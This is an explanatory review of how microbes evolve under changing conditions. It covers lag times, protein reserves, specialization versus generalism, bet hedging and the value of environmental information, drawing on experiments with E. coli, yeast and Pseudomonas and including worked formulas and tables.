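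The lag should end shortly after the drug is gone. A cell that wakes an hour early will probably die. If cells double every half hour, one that wakes an hour late has a quarter as many descendants as one that wakes on time. Waking late does much less harm than waking early, so the average lag should be somewhat longer than the exposure, as it was in all three cases. Three durations are too few to show how exact the match is, and in the last case the lag was two hours too long. But longer exposures clearly led to longer lags, and this pattern took only about ten days to evolve.

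In the Long-Term Evolution Experiment, where daily transfers bring food and no drug, selection instead removed the lag. Fridman and colleagues' bacteria tolerate ampicillin, but their lag is matched to the schedule of exposure. On a day without the drug, a cell that waited ten hours to grow would fall far behind its competitors.

### How large should the reserve be?

Omer and colleagues calculated how much protein a population should evolve to hold back when its food keeps changing. In the simplest case, two equally good foods alternate, and each time the cells multiply by a factor *D* before the food runs out. Let *f* be the share of metabolic protein that works on the present food, and λ\* the growth rate if all of it did. As long as enzymes and not ribosomes limit growth, the growth rate is *f*λ\*. With θ = 1, the lag is τ ln(*f*/(1 − *f*)), so the time to use up the food is

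τ ln(*f*/(1 − *f*)) + ln *D*/(*f*λ\*).

In the model, the type that would use up the food soonest on its own always wins. Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives the best share, *f* = ln *D*/(ln *D* + τλ\*). The table uses *D* = 100, τ = 1 hour and λ\* = 1 per hour.

| Metabolic protein used for the present food | Growth rate (per hour) | Lag (hours) | Time to use up the food (hours) |
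|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0.50 | 0 | 9.2 |
| 70 per cent | 0.70 | 0.8 | 7.4 |
| 82 per cent (best) | 0.82 | 1.5 | 7.1 |
| 90 per cent | 0.90 | 2.2 | 7.3 |
| 99 per cent | 0.99 | 4.6 | 9.2 |

The winner grows 18 per cent more slowly than it could. If the cells multiplied 10,000-fold between changes, the best share would rise to 90 per cent, because fast growth matters more than a short lag when the cells grow for a long time.

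With more than two foods, the model predicts that cells will divide the reserve according to how often each food comes next. If acetate follows glucose 70 per cent of the time and maltose 30 per cent, the cell should put 70 per cent of its reserve into enzymes for acetate. This shortens the average lag by five minutes compared with an even split. At a growth rate of 0.82 per hour, five extra minutes of growth give about 7 per cent more cells in every cycle, a difference that selection could easily act on.

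Omer and colleagues tested these predictions only in simulations. Experiments support the trade-off between growth and lag, but that doesn't count as a successful prediction because they built the trade-off into the model. The closest existing experiment, which alternated glucose and acetate, produced two types with different strategies instead of one best allocation. That doesn't refute the model, since glucose and acetate are not equally good foods, and Omer and colleagues expect that such differences could let several strategies coexist. The model also assumes that mutations can adjust each reserve freely, which real regulation may not allow.

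Other species can also change which feeding strategy does best. In *Fitness advantage of sequential metabolic strategies emerges from community interactions*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) simulated microbes that reserve between 0 and 10 per cent of their metabolic protein for each food they are not using. Some ate all the available foods at once, and others ate one food at a time. In contests between two species, those that ate everything at once usually won, because they had shorter lags. In communities assembled from 100 species, those that ate one food at a time made up as much as 85 per cent of the surviving biomass when reserves were small, and the two strategies were equal at a reserve of about 3 per cent per food. By the time a species had finished its favourite food, others had often eaten the rest, so it had nothing to switch to and its long lag no longer mattered. These predictions,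 too, still need to be tested in living communities.

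## Do constant environments produce specialists and changing ones generalists?

A specialist grows well in a narrow range of environments, and a generalist grows well in many. *Beyond Resistance*, a review of how bacteria survive antibiotics (Rapacka-Zdonczyk, 2026), gives the usual rule that constant environments promote specialists, while fluctuating ones tend to favour generalists and cells that adjust to their surroundings. The rule has important exceptions. Some bacteria lived on glucose for 50,000 generations and kept most of their ability to grow on other foods. Others were switched between glucose and lactose every day and lost the control that turns their lactose genes off.

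A generalist is a hedged design only if its extra abilities slow its growth in the present environment. If they don't, it can match the specialist in every environment without giving anything up.

### Two ways to lose an ability

A population that lives on glucose and is never exposed to maltose can lose the ability to use maltose in two ways. In antagonistic pleiotropy, a mutation that speeds growth on glucose also harms growth on maltose, and selection spreads it because of its benefit on glucose. In mutation accumulation, a mutation damages a maltose gene but doesn't affect growth on glucose, so selection doesn't remove it and it can spread through the whole population by chance.

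Trade-offs should cause most losses early, while beneficial mutations are spreading fastest. Replicate populations should often lose the same abilities, because they are adapting to the same conditions. Mutation accumulation should cause losses at a steady rate, and the abilities lost should differ among populations. It should also cause far more losses in mutators, populations with faulty DNA repair that mutate about 100 times as fast as normal.

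Mutations that don't affect fitness accumulate in a population at the rate they arise in a single genome. *The Origins of Specialization* (Cooper 2014) puts that rate at about one per 1,000 generations for the ancestor of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment. In 20,000 generations, a population with a normal mutation rate would collect about 20 such mutations among more than 4,000 genes, too few to damage the same pathways in population after population. A mutator population, which has a much higher mutation rate, would collect about 2,000.

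One complication is hitchhiking, in which a mutation that damages a maltose gene occurs in a cell that also has a beneficial mutation, and the two spread together. This can cause early losses without any trade-off, though it wouldn't explain why many populations lose the same ability.

### Fifty thousand generations on glucose

Vaughn Cooper first tested these predictions on the experiment's 12 *E. coli* populations in a doctoral dissertation, *Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli* (2000). Cooper and Richard Lenski published the main results the same year. Cooper put bacteria on plates with 95 different foods and a dye that changes as cells respire, and 64 of the foods gave usable readings.

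After 2,000 generations, the populations as a group respired less than the ancestor on nine foods. The number was 16 after 10,000 generations and still 16 after 20,000. Three populations had been mutators for most of that time, yet their range of foods was not significantly narrower than that of the eight others. Cooper concluded that trade-offs mattered more than mutation accumulation. The early, shared losses support this, but a comparison of three populations with eight could easily miss a moderate difference.

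The clearest trade-off involved the sugar ribose. All 12 populations lost the ability to use it within 2,000 generations, because a mobile piece of DNA beside the ribose genes caused deletions in those genes. Cooper found that such a deletion slightly increases fitness on glucose. The mobile DNA also makes these deletions unusually frequent, so selection alone doesn't explain why all 12 populations had them.

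*Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution* (Leiby and Marx, 2014) showed that the dye readings from the plates were misleading. By this measure, the evolved bacteria had become worse at using glucose, although their fitness on glucose had risen by about 70 per cent in 20,000 generations. A population that had evolved to eat citrate scored no better on citrate than the others. The bacteria had apparently become worse at changing the dye, whatever they were eating.

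Leiby and Marx therefore measured growth rates in well-mixed cultures, mostly on foods for which the plates had shown losses. The table gives the number of strain-food pairs, including only foods on which the ancestor could grow.

| Generation | Mutation rate | Faster than ancestor | Slower than ancestor | Share slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | Normal | 118 | 58 | 33 per cent |
| 20,000 | Mutator | 47 | 41 | 47 per cent |
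| 50,000 | Normal | 80 | 52 | 39 per cent |
| 50,000 | Mutator | 39 | 115 | 75 per cent |

At 20,000 generations, gains in growth outnumbered losses in both the mutator strains and the strains with a normal mutation rate. By 50,000, five of the seven mutator strains grew more slowly on almost every food. One of the two exceptions had become a mutator late, and the other lived partly on material from dead cells. The normal strains still had more gains than losses, even though Leiby and Marx had chosen foods on which they expected losses.

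A further test was for accumulated damage to proteins. Random mutations often make a protein's folded shape less stable, and cooling should partly compensate. When strains from generation 50,000 were grown at 30 °C instead of their usual 37 °C, the mutators did better relative to the ancestor in 98 cases and worse in 37. The other strains split almost evenly, 56 to 57. Cooling also restored growth in 35 of the 61 cases in which a mutator had stopped growing on a food. Mutators from generation 20,000 weren't sensitive to heat in this way, so faulty DNA repair doesn't cause the sensitivity directly.

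Mutation accumulation therefore explains most of the mutators' losses. The causes of the 52 losses in the other strains are less clear. Trade-offs can produce different losses in different populations, because populations can adapt through different beneficial mutations. Leiby and Marx point out that only moving individual mutations between strains can determine the cause. Cooper accepted the new evidence in 2014 but still linked some early losses, such as those on maltose and galactose, to selection. The dissertation also reports that the populations came to grow faster at moderate temperatures and more slowly at extreme ones, mostly within the first 2,000 generations, which also suggests a trade-off.

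The normal strains probably lost so little partly because many pathways put little burden on the cell, as is true of the lac operon when it is switched off. The environment is also less constant than it seems. The bacteria use up their glucose within a few hours and excrete acetate, the food on which they improved most consistently.

*Experimental evolution of the grain of metabolic specialization in yeast* (2016) sets out a principle that could help predict which abilities a population will lose. Similar tasks should interfere less with each other, so adaptation to one food should do the least harm to growth on foods that use the same pathway. Leiby and Marx tested a version of this idea by calculating which reactions *E. coli* needs for each food. Similarity to glucose in these reactions did not predict the changes in growth.

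### Yeast in eleven environments

Twelve populations in one environment can't show how much the outcome depends on that environment. For *Chance and necessity in the pleiotropic consequences of adaptation for budding yeast* (2020), Jerison, Nguyen Ba and colleagues evolved 20 populations of yeast in each of 11 environments for about 700 generations. The environments differed in sugar, salt, acidity or temperature. The researchers then measured the fitness of one clone from each surviving population in its own environment and in others.

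Most clones had specialised to some degree, becoming fitter in their home environment and less fit in several others. In most environments, the typical resident was fitter than clones that had evolved elsewhere. But clones from the same environment often differed. A clone's home environment and its most common kinds of genetic change together explained about 60 per cent of the variation in fitness away from home. Jerison and colleagues attribute the other 40 per cent to chance, meaning mutations with unpredictable side effects.

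One apparent disadvantage of specialization was due to the competitor used to measure fitness. Many clones were 10 to 40 per cent less fit than the ancestor in standard medium, on galactose and at low temperature. They had lost a virus that lives in yeast cells and provides both a toxin and protection against it, so the ancestor was poisoning them. When they competed against an ancestor that lacked the virus, the large disadvantage at low temperature disappeared. Lower relative fitness therefore doesn't always mean that a cell grows more slowly.

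To test whether some trade-offs are unavoidable, the researchers compared clones without this complication across ranges of salt, acidity and temperature. On average, clones did worse the more an environment differed from the one they had evolved in. But many that had evolved at one extreme also improved at the other, and almost every environment produced some clones that improved across the whole range. The clearest exception was yeast from acidic media, which always did worse in the most alkaline medium.

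Physiology therefore doesn't rule out generalists, but mutations that help everywhere are less common than mutations that help only in some environments. Suppose half of the mutations that help in the home environment do harm elsewhere. A clone with one mutation that helps at home has a 1 in 2 chance of carrying none that does harm elsewhere, but a clone with five has only a 1 in 32 chance. Long adaptation to one environment should then produce specialists even though nothing selects against generalists.

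The side effects are somewhat predictable. *Evolution of haploid and diploid populations* (2023) found that yeast lineages with beneficial mutations in the same gene tended to do well or badly in the same other environments.

Early mutations may also help more broadly than later ones. In *A high-resolution two-step evolution experiment in yeast*, Kinsler and colleagues (2024) studied yeast that ferments glucose to ethanol and then respires the ethanol. About 85 per cent of the first beneficial mutations improved growth in both phases. They then let five of these mutants evolve further. According to the commentary *Regulatory networks may evolve to favor adaptive foresight* (2024), mutants whose first change was in a glucose-sensing pathway typically gained second mutations that improved only respiration. Every growth cycle included both phases, so selection favoured improvement in both. The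 experiment therefore shows how broadly a single mutation can act, but not what happens to abilities that cells never use.

### Escaping a trade-off by regulation

A cell can sometimes avoid a trade-off by changing its behaviour with the environment. To measure the advantage of doing so, Poelwijk, de Vos and Tans (2011), in *Tradeoffs and Optimality in the Evolution of Gene Regulation*, gave *E. coli* an artificial operon controlled by the lac repressor. One of its genes protects the cell from the antibiotic chloramphenicol. Another makes an enzyme that turns sucrose into long chains, which interfere with the cell wall. The operon should therefore be on in chloramphenicol and off in sucrose.

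A cell that can't regulate the operon has to use one level of expression in both media. At mild doses, a moderate level protects the cell enough from the antibiotic without doing much damage in sucrose. At strong doses, the cell needs more protection and tolerates less of the harmful enzyme, so no level works in both media. The invented growth rates below, in doublings per hour, show the effect.

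| Expression | Mild doses: sucrose, antibiotic | Average | Strong doses: sucrose, antibiotic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always low | 1.8, 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8, 0 | 0.9 |
| Always moderate | 1.6, 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Low in sucrose, high in antibiotic | 1.8, 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8, 1.8 | 1.8 |

A plot of growth in one medium against growth in the other, across all fixed expression levels, curves outward at mild doses and inward at strong ones. Poelwijk and colleagues measured both shapes. The ecologist Richard Levins argued in the 1960s that an outward curve favours intermediate generalists and an inward curve favours specialists. A cell that regulates expression can do better than any point on the curve, and it gains most when the curve bends inward.

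The researchers then made the existing regulation harmful by adding IPTG, which normally turns the operon on, to the sucrose medium and leaving it out of the antibiotic medium. The bacteria could do well in both media only by reversing their response to IPTG. In each of three rounds, the researchers made about a million random variants of the repressor gene and grew the bacteria for six hours in each medium.

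After the first round, all 35 sampled variants had stopped responding to IPTG, and each expressed its operon at a fixed level. After the second, about half had a reversed response. After the third, no unresponsive variants remained in the sample, and four of the 35 were within 10 per cent of the best possible growth rate. In most reversed repressors, one particular mutation first removed the normal response, and further mutations then created the new one. When the researchers tested an altered repressor directly, it bound its DNA site only when IPTG was present.

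This is strong evidence that selection can favour a new form of regulation and bring it close to an optimum. But the experiment made the solution easier to find. The researchers introduced several mutations into the repressor gene at once and returned the mutated genes to cells with fresh copies of the rest of the operon. In an ordinary population, a mutant could have avoided the harm in sucrose by losing the function of the gene that causes it, while keeping the gene that protects against the antibiotic.

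### When regulation is worth losing

*Adaptive Evolution of the Lactose Utilization Network in Experimentally Evolved Populations* (Quan et al., 2012) studied spontaneous mutations in *E. coli* with the natural lac operon. It followed 24 populations for 2,000 generations. Six grew on glucose, six on lactose, six on both together, and six on glucose and lactose on alternate days. The alternating populations ended up consisting almost entirely of bacteria that made Lac proteins all the time, usually because their repressor gene was broken, even though regulation would seem most useful in that environment.

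This is because the broken gene, when the researchers put it into the ancestor, lowered fitness by 4.0 per cent on glucose but raised it by 8.9 per cent on lactose and 6.6 per cent under daily alternation. The mutants already had Lac proteins, so they started growing sooner after a switch from glucose to lactose. If the mutants lost the full 4 per cent on glucose days, they must have gained about 17 per cent on lactose days to average 6.6. They are therefore a hedged design that became generalist by losing regulation rather than improving it.

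The mixed-sugar populations evolved differently. In four of the six, the repressor still worked but bound its DNA site less tightly. Quan and colleagues could measure no advantage of this weaker binding over a broken repressor, although it had looked like an adaptation to mixed sugar. When they repeated the experiment with 12 new mixed-sugar populations, broken repressors took over in all of them. Mutations that break the repressor arise about 1,000 times as often as the binding-site mutations. The original pattern was statistically striking but may have been chance, so a difference between a few replicate populations is weak evidence that their environments selected for different designs.

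### A mixture is not always a reason to keep an ability

A food can be present without selecting for cells that use it. In *Simultaneous optimization of lignocellulosic sugar catabolism via systematic laboratory evolution*, Woo, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied *Pseudomonas putida*, a soil bacterium that lives on glucose, using a strain engineered to also have enzymes for xylose and arabinose, two other sugars. They evolved four populations in each of six regimes for roughly 400 to 700 generations and examined clones from the end of each line.

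| Sugar supply | What happened to growth on xylose and arabinose |
|---|---|
| Glucose only | Three of four clones could no longer use xylose |
| Xylose only | Growth on xylose up to 1.5 times as fast |
| Arabinose only | Growth on arabinose up to 4.1 times as fast; one of four clones could no longer use xylose |
| Plentiful mixture, renewed before it ran out | All four clones lost the use of xylose |
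| Scarce mixture, all of it used up before renewal | Faster growth on both, up to threefold on arabinose |
| A different sugar at each transfer | Faster growth on xylose, no significant gain on arabinose |

In the plentiful mixture, a cell without the xylose enzymes could always eat something else, and it saved the resources needed to make them. In the scarce mixture, the bacteria had to use all three sugars before they received more. The best clone that evolved in the scarce mixture grew 1.4 times as fast as its ancestor on a mixture of the three.

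None of the clones lost the arabinose pathway, which may be because it slowed growth less than the xylose pathway did. On glucose, a related strain with the xylose pathway grew 19 per cent more slowly than one without it. Adding the arabinose pathway lowered growth by a further 9 per cent, but this difference was not statistically significant. The two main xylose enzymes made up only 2.8 per cent of the cell's protein. Making this much protein should by itself slow growth by perhaps 3 to 6 per cent. The enzymes also do harm when there is no xylose, because one turns glucose into fructose, which this strain uses poorly, and the other wastes ATP.

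Several populations that needed xylose became better generalists by keeping the pathway and evolving versions of the second enzyme that wasted six to ten times less ATP. These versions were also much less active on the enzyme's proper target.

Competitors can also limit the evolution of generalists. *Competition constrains parasite adaptation to thermal heterogeneity* (2026) reports that alternating temperatures selected for generalists when a bacteria-infecting virus grew alone, but that a second virus in the same culture limited its adaptation.

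### How often and how fast conditions change

The cost of an ability and the frequency with which cells need it together determine whether it pays. Suppose it costs *c* doublings in each period when the cell doesn't need it and saves *g* doublings in each period when the cell does. It pays on average if the cell needs it in more than

*c*/(*c* + *g*)

of all periods. For *P. putida*, each transfer allowed roughly six doublings. A cost of 19 per cent makes *c* about 1.1, and a cell that can't use xylose misses about six doublings when it is the only food, so *g* is 6. The pathway should then pay if xylose arrives in more than about one transfer in six. In the alternating regime it arrived in one in three, and the clones kept the pathway. In the plentiful mixture *g* was close to zero, and they lost it.

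Making Lac proteins all the time causes a 4 per cent loss on glucose days and a 17 per cent gain on lactose days. By the same formula, it should be an advantage overall if more than about one day in five brings lactose. A population that met single days of lactose less often than that should keep the normal lac repressor. This estimate is rough, because the gain on lactose days comes from the alternation experiment and would differ if lactose lasted for several days.

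These averages matter only if conditions change before one type can take over. In a flask that starts each day with 5 million cells, a single mutant that completes 10 per cent more doublings needs about 220 generations, or just over a month, to make up half the population. Selection can therefore act on the average when conditions change daily, while changes every few years would let one specialist after another take over. Rapacka-Zdonczyk notes that a response may bring no benefit if conditions change faster than cells can adjust. A fixed compromise may then do better than regulation, if one level works tolerably in all the conditions.

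Niimi, Furusawa and Himeoka (2026) point out in *Population dynamics of generalist and specialist strategies under feast-famine cycles* that cells which grow fast when food is plentiful tend to die faster when it is scarce, so a specialist may lose its earlier lead during a famine.

When environments change slowly, populations are especially likely to lose abilities that are a burden to maintain. Several of the *P. putida* clones lost the ability to use xylose through deletion of the genes for it. Their descendants can't easily regain those genes, even if xylose returns often.

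## When does varying at random beat sensing the environment?

A population of genetically identical cells can be ready for several conditions at once if the cells differ at random, so that a few already suit whatever comes next. Biologists call this bet hedging. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* traces the idea to annual plants, whose seeds don't all germinate in the same year. A plant whose seeds all sprouted together could lose them all in a drought. A sensor lets all the cells change when conditions do, but it takes resources to build and run, and the response takes time.

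### Why the average logarithm matters

Suppose a population multiplies by *R*₁ in the first period, *R*₂ in the second, and so on. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so after *T* periods

(1/*T*) ln(final size/initial size) = (ln *R*₁ + ln *R*₂ + … + ln *R*_T)/*T*.

Over a long run, each kind of period occurs about as often as its probability suggests, and the right-hand side settles at the average of ln *R*. The type with the highest average logarithm almost certainly ends up the most numerous. Biologists also call this having the highest geometric mean fitness. (Doublings per day, as in the earlier table of mild and hot days, are already logarithms, so a plain average worked there.)

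Take good periods with probability 0.9 and bad ones with probability 0.1. Type A cells double in good periods and die in bad ones, while type B cells neither grow nor die. In every period, a genotype makes a random share *x* of its cells type A and the rest type B. It therefore multiplies by 1 + *x* in a good period and by 1 − *x* in a bad one, and its long-run growth is

*G* = 0.9 ln(1 + *x*) + 0.1 ln(1 − *x*).

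This is highest where 0.9/(1 + *x*) = 0.1/(1 − *x*), which gives *x* = 0.8.

| Share of type A | Average factor per period | Average logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 50 per cent | 1.40 | 0.30 |
| 80 per cent (best) | 1.64 | 0.37 |
| 90 per cent | 1.72 | 0.35 |
| 99 per cent | 1.79 | 0.16 |
| 100 per cent | 1.80 | Extinction |

The genotype that makes only type A has the highest average factor and still dies out. After ten periods its expected size is 357 cells per founder, but that average comes from a 35 per cent chance of 1,024 cells and a 65 per cent chance of none. With nine good periods and one bad one, the 80 per cent mixture grows about 40-fold.

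This calculation assumes that bad periods hit all the cells at once. Bergstrom and Lachmann's *The fitness value of information* contrasts drought, which affects everyone at once, with predation, which mostly strikes individuals separately. If each type A cell had its own 10 per cent chance of dying, a large population of type A would lose about a tenth of its cells in every period and still multiply by 1.8. Hedging would then only slow its growth. Hedging also helps only if bad periods are severe. In the example, making only type A becomes the best strategy once more than about 18 per cent of type A cells survive a bad period.

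A small population may die out before its long-run growth rate matters. *Pareto-optimal trade-off for phenotypic switching of populations in a stochastic environment* (2022) studies the trade-off between average growth and its variance, which its simulations link to the risk of extinction. In the example, cutting the share of type A from 80 to 60 per cent lowers average growth by 10 per cent and the standard deviation of growth by 37 per cent.

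### What a signal is worth

A perfect sensor that didn't lower growth would let every cell be type A in good periods and type B in bad ones. Growth would then be 0.9 ln 2, or about 0.62 per period, compared with 0.37 for the best mixture. The sensor is therefore worth having only if it lowers growth by less than about 0.26 per period.

Bergstrom and Lachmann proved that a signal can't raise a population's long-term growth rate by more than the information it carries. They compare an informed population with an uninformed one that uses the same responses at random, each as often as the informed population does. If a signal occurs with probability *q*, at least a share *q* of the uninformed cells make the right response to it, so in that period the uninformed population's growth factor is at least *q* times the informed population's. Its average log growth per period is therefore lower by at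 most the average of −ln *q*, which is the entropy of the signal, a measure of how unpredictable it is.

In the example, the information in a perfect forecast equals the entropy of the environment, −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or about 0.33. The forecast is worth only 0.26 because type B cells survive good periods, so being the wrong type isn't always fatal. If it were always fatal, the forecast's value would equal its information. Suppose, for instance, that there are ten equally likely environments and only the matching type survives in each. An uninformed population that makes all ten types in equal numbers keeps a tenth of its cells, but with a signal that rules out five environments, it can make only the other five types and keep a fifth.

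Cells with an imperfect sensor often do best if they keep hedging. Suppose a sensor detects 80 per cent of bad periods and gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of good ones. After an alarm, the chance of a bad period is 47 per cent and the best share of type A is 6 per cent. Without an alarm, the chance is 2.4 per cent and the best share is 95 per cent. With these shares, the population grows by 0.48 per period, which is 0.11 more than with the best uninformed mixture. This gain equals the information in the alarm.

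The first small amount of information about the environment increases a population's growth the most. Chatterjee, Nieto and colleagues (2025), in *Information and fitness in two-state systems*, analyse a model with two equally common environments. By their formulas, a population whose cells match the environment 75 per cent of the time gets half the largest possible gain in growth, with only 19 per cent of the information needed for a perfect match.

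The bound assumes that every cell receives the same signal. *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments* (Rivoire and Leibler, 2010) shows that a population can exceed it if each cell's sensor makes its own errors. Suppose two environments are equally likely and only cells that match the current one survive. A shared forecast that is right 90 per cent of the time raises the log growth rate by only 0.37 per period, because the population has to hedge against the forecast being wrong. If each cell instead acts on its own equally accurate reading, 90 per cent of the cells are right in every period, compared with half without a sensor. The gain is then ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59, because the cells' independent errors already provide the hedge.

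### How fast should cells switch?

In these examples, every cell gets a new type in each period. Real microbes often spend many generations in one environment and pass their state on to their daughter cells. Edo Kussell and Stanislas Leibler published the standard model for this case in 2005, and de Groot and colleagues later extended it. In the model, each environment has one phenotype (a cell's observable state) that grows fastest in it. Hedging cells switch between phenotypes at fixed random rates, whereas sensing cells detect the new environment and switch to the right phenotype.

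Kussell and Leibler found that the best random switching rates match the statistics of the environment. The rate of switching from one phenotype to another should be the probability that the environment suited to the second follows the environment suited to the first, divided by the average duration of the first environment. If glucose lasts 100 hours on average and lactose follows it 70 per cent of the time, cells suited to glucose should switch to the lactose phenotype at 0.007 per hour.

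Hedging slows growth in two ways. Cells keep leaving the best phenotype, which at the optimal rate makes the population about *e* (2.7) times smaller by the end of each environment, however long it lasts. After a change, the few cells that already suit the new environment also need time to take over. A sensor avoids both problems but slows growth all the time. It is worth having if it lowers the growth rate by less than

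[1 + ln(Δτ/2) − ln(1 + Δ/*H*) + *I*]/τ,

where τ is the average duration of an environment, Δ the growth advantage of the right phenotype, *H* the rate at which sensing cells respond, and *I* the entropy of the next environment. The table uses this formula with Δ and *H* both at 1 per hour, for cells that grow at 1 per hour in the right phenotype and not at all in a wrong one.

| Average duration of an environment | Largest acceptable slowdown if the next environment is certain | Largest acceptable slowdown if ten are equally likely |
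|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 13 per cent | 25 per cent |
| 200 hours | 2.5 per cent | 3.6 per cent |
| 2,000 hours | 0.4 per cent | 0.5 per cent |

Random switching therefore does best when changes are rare, and a sensor does best when the next environment is hard to predict. But even in the last row, a sensor could still do better if it slowed growth only slightly. If useless protein slows growth by one to two times its share of the total, as estimated earlier, a sensor that makes up 0.1 per cent of the cell's protein slows growth by only 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. Saving protein is therefore unlikely to explain most random switching. Random switching makes more sense when cells have no sensor for the change or when the change kills them before they can respond.

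The optimal switching rates are derived for environments that last long enough for the best phenotype to take over. *Exact results for the evolution of stochastic switching* (2010) derives conditions under which cells do best never to switch, and finds an abrupt boundary between these conditions and those that favor switching.

### Persisters and engineered switches

An antibiotic can kill a cell before the cell responds to it. A few cells in a sensitive population, called persisters, often survive a dose. Their descendants are as sensitive as the original population, so persisters are not resistant mutants. In 2004, Balaban, Merrin and colleagues followed single *E. coli* cells in microfluidic devices, which hold cells in tiny channels under a microscope. They reported in *Bacterial persistence as a phenotypic switch* that cells switched between normal growth and a slow-growing persister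 state, so the population already varied before the antibiotic arrived.

That fits bet hedging well, and the dormant cells would slow the population's growth very little. If one cell in 1,000 is dormant at any time, the population falls only about one doubling behind in 1,000 generations. But because the effect is so small, selection would also be slow to remove dormant cells that arise by accident. The experiment shows that the variation comes first and can save cells, but it doesn't show that selection favoured the variation for that reason.

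In *Stochastic Phenotype Switching to Counteract Fluctuations in the Environment* (2008), Acar, Mettetal and van Oudenaarden tested whether yeast grow better when their switching rate matches how often the environment changes. They altered the circuit that controls the use of the sugar galactose to make one strain that switched quickly between two states and another that switched slowly. The fast switchers grew better when conditions changed often, and the slow switchers when conditions changed rarely. This supports the theory's prediction about which rate is better, but because the researchers engineered both rates, it doesn't show that evolution produces the better one.

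In *Experimental evolution of bet hedging* (2009), Beaumont, Gallie and colleagues saw switching evolve on its own in the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. They favoured new phenotypes in 12 lines by starting each round with cells whose colonies looked different from those of the previous founder. At first, each new colony type came from a new mutation. In two lines, a genotype then evolved that switched rapidly between two colony types without further mutation. One of these genotypes had accumulated nine mutations, the last of which caused the switching.

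This is the clearest evidence here that selection can produce random switching. However, the regime favored novelty in every round, much more consistently than most natural environments would. Even so, switching appeared in only two lines.

### Early and late risers

Starved bacteria differ in how long they take to start growing again. In *Wide lag time distributions break a trade-off between reproduction and survival* (2020), Moreno-Gámez, Kiviet and colleagues grew *E. coli* on glucose, starved it for about 32 hours, then gave it lactose. The first cells divided more than ten hours before the last. At roughly one doubling an hour, an early cell could leave about 1,000 times as many descendants as a genetically identical late one.

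The average lag is therefore a poor guide to how a population grows. Suppose single-cell lags follow a gamma distribution, a common description of waiting times, with mean *u* and variance *uv*. If cells double *r* times an hour once they start, the lag makes the population smaller by the factor

(1 + *vr* ln 2)^(*u*/*v*).

With one doubling an hour, a mean lag of 10 hours and *v* = 0.5, the population is about 380 times smaller than it would be without a lag. With a mean of 15 hours but *v* = 4, it is only about 145 times smaller. Late cells hardly slow the population because early cells produce most of the descendants. In simulations of the second population, the 5 per cent of cells that started within five hours produced more than 70 per cent of the descendants.

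Cells that are late to divide can also survive when early ones die. Moreno-Gámez and colleagues gave the bacteria ampicillin for 80 minutes, starting 8.6 hours after the switch to lactose, and tracked 291 cells. Cells that had not yet divided were much more likely to survive than those that had.

The researchers evolved six populations for about 600 generations to test whether selection could narrow the range of lags. In each cycle, the populations spent 40 hours in glucose medium, mostly starving, and then eight hours in lactose. The lags became shorter and much less variable. All six populations acquired mutations in the lac repressor that left their lactose genes permanently on, and the evolved strains survived ampicillin less well than their ancestor.

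The opposite result, a wide distribution of lag times that evolves as a hedge, comes only from the model. In some of the model's growth cycles, an antibiotic pulse arrives four hours after the food and kills nearly all dividing cells but only 30 per cent of the others. If the pulse comes in 10 per cent of cycles, immediate growth is best. If it comes in 90 per cent, all cells should wait until it has passed. At 50 per cent, a wide spread of lag times is best.

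The experiments agree with the two extremes, since steady feeding shortened the lag here and Fridman and colleagues' regular doses of ampicillin lengthened it. The crucial test would be to give the drug unpredictably and see whether the spread widens. A wide spread isn't enough evidence by itself, because in one version of the model, selection for growth alone increases the variance relative to the mean. This happens because a few very early cells are valuable enough to make up for the late ones.

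### What would prove a hedge?

Cells in one culture may differ because of ordinary molecular noise, slight differences in their surroundings or different genes. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* notes that even genetic differences are hard to rule out. Researchers therefore first have to show that one genotype produces all the cell types, and does so before the environmental change that the variation is supposed to prepare for.

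Calling random variation a hedge also requires evidence of a benefit over time. A strain that varies should grow more slowly than a less variable one in steady conditions but outgrow it over a realistic sequence of environments. Researchers have to measure how often bad conditions occur. By this standard, the 7 per cent of yeast cells that fail to restart glycolysis may be a hedge, but this has not been established.

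Selection can adjust the amount of variation only if genotypes differ in it. Maloney, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Drift in individual behavioral phenotype as a strategy for unpredictable worlds*, found such differences in fruit flies by recording how often they turned left or right in a maze. Ten lines of flies, each nearly uniform genetically, differed both in how much individuals varied at the start of adulthood and in how much each fly's preference wandered from day to day. The two kinds of variation were independent across lines, so selection could probably change one without the other. In their model, wandering preferences are favoured when conditions fluctuate fast relative to the time a fly takes to mature, and fixed differences between flies are favoured when conditions fluctuate more slowly. These results make an adaptive role plausible, but they don't show that turning preferences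 evolved as a hedge.

### Two yeast cases from 2025

Genetically identical yeast cells split into two groups when their sugar changes from glucose to maltose. Some cells, the recoverers, start growing again after a few hours. Others, the arresters, don't resume growth on maltose within a 24-hour experiment, but do if glucose returns. Earlier measurements found that arresters grow faster on glucose than recoverers, which resembles the average growth–lag trade-off in bacteria.

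In *Phenotypic heterogeneity in lag reflects an evolutionarily stable bet-hedging strategy*, George, Wingreen and Reddy (2025) calculated which mixture of cells would grow fastest in the long run if the two sugars alternated at random. They let the lag take any value and assumed that cells with longer lags grow faster on glucose. The best population never needed more than two types. It had either a single type or a mixture of recoverers with one finite lag and arresters with an infinite one, depending on how often the sugars changed and on the shape of the trade-off between lag and growth.

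In the model, the growth a cell gains by extending its lag falls as a power of the lag. The chance that maltose lasts long enough for the cell to lose anything by waiting falls faster, exponentially. Once the lag is long enough, extending it therefore always helps, so a cell that won't recover quickly does best with an infinite lag, meaning it never switches to maltose.

The model also predicts that, across different histories of sugar changes, populations whose recoverers are slower should have fewer of them. George and colleagues found this pattern in existing data from wild strains, strains evolved through six to eight cycles of glucose and maltose, and cultures kept on glucose for different lengths of time. This is better evidence for the theory than the split alone, because the theory links two features that could have varied independently.

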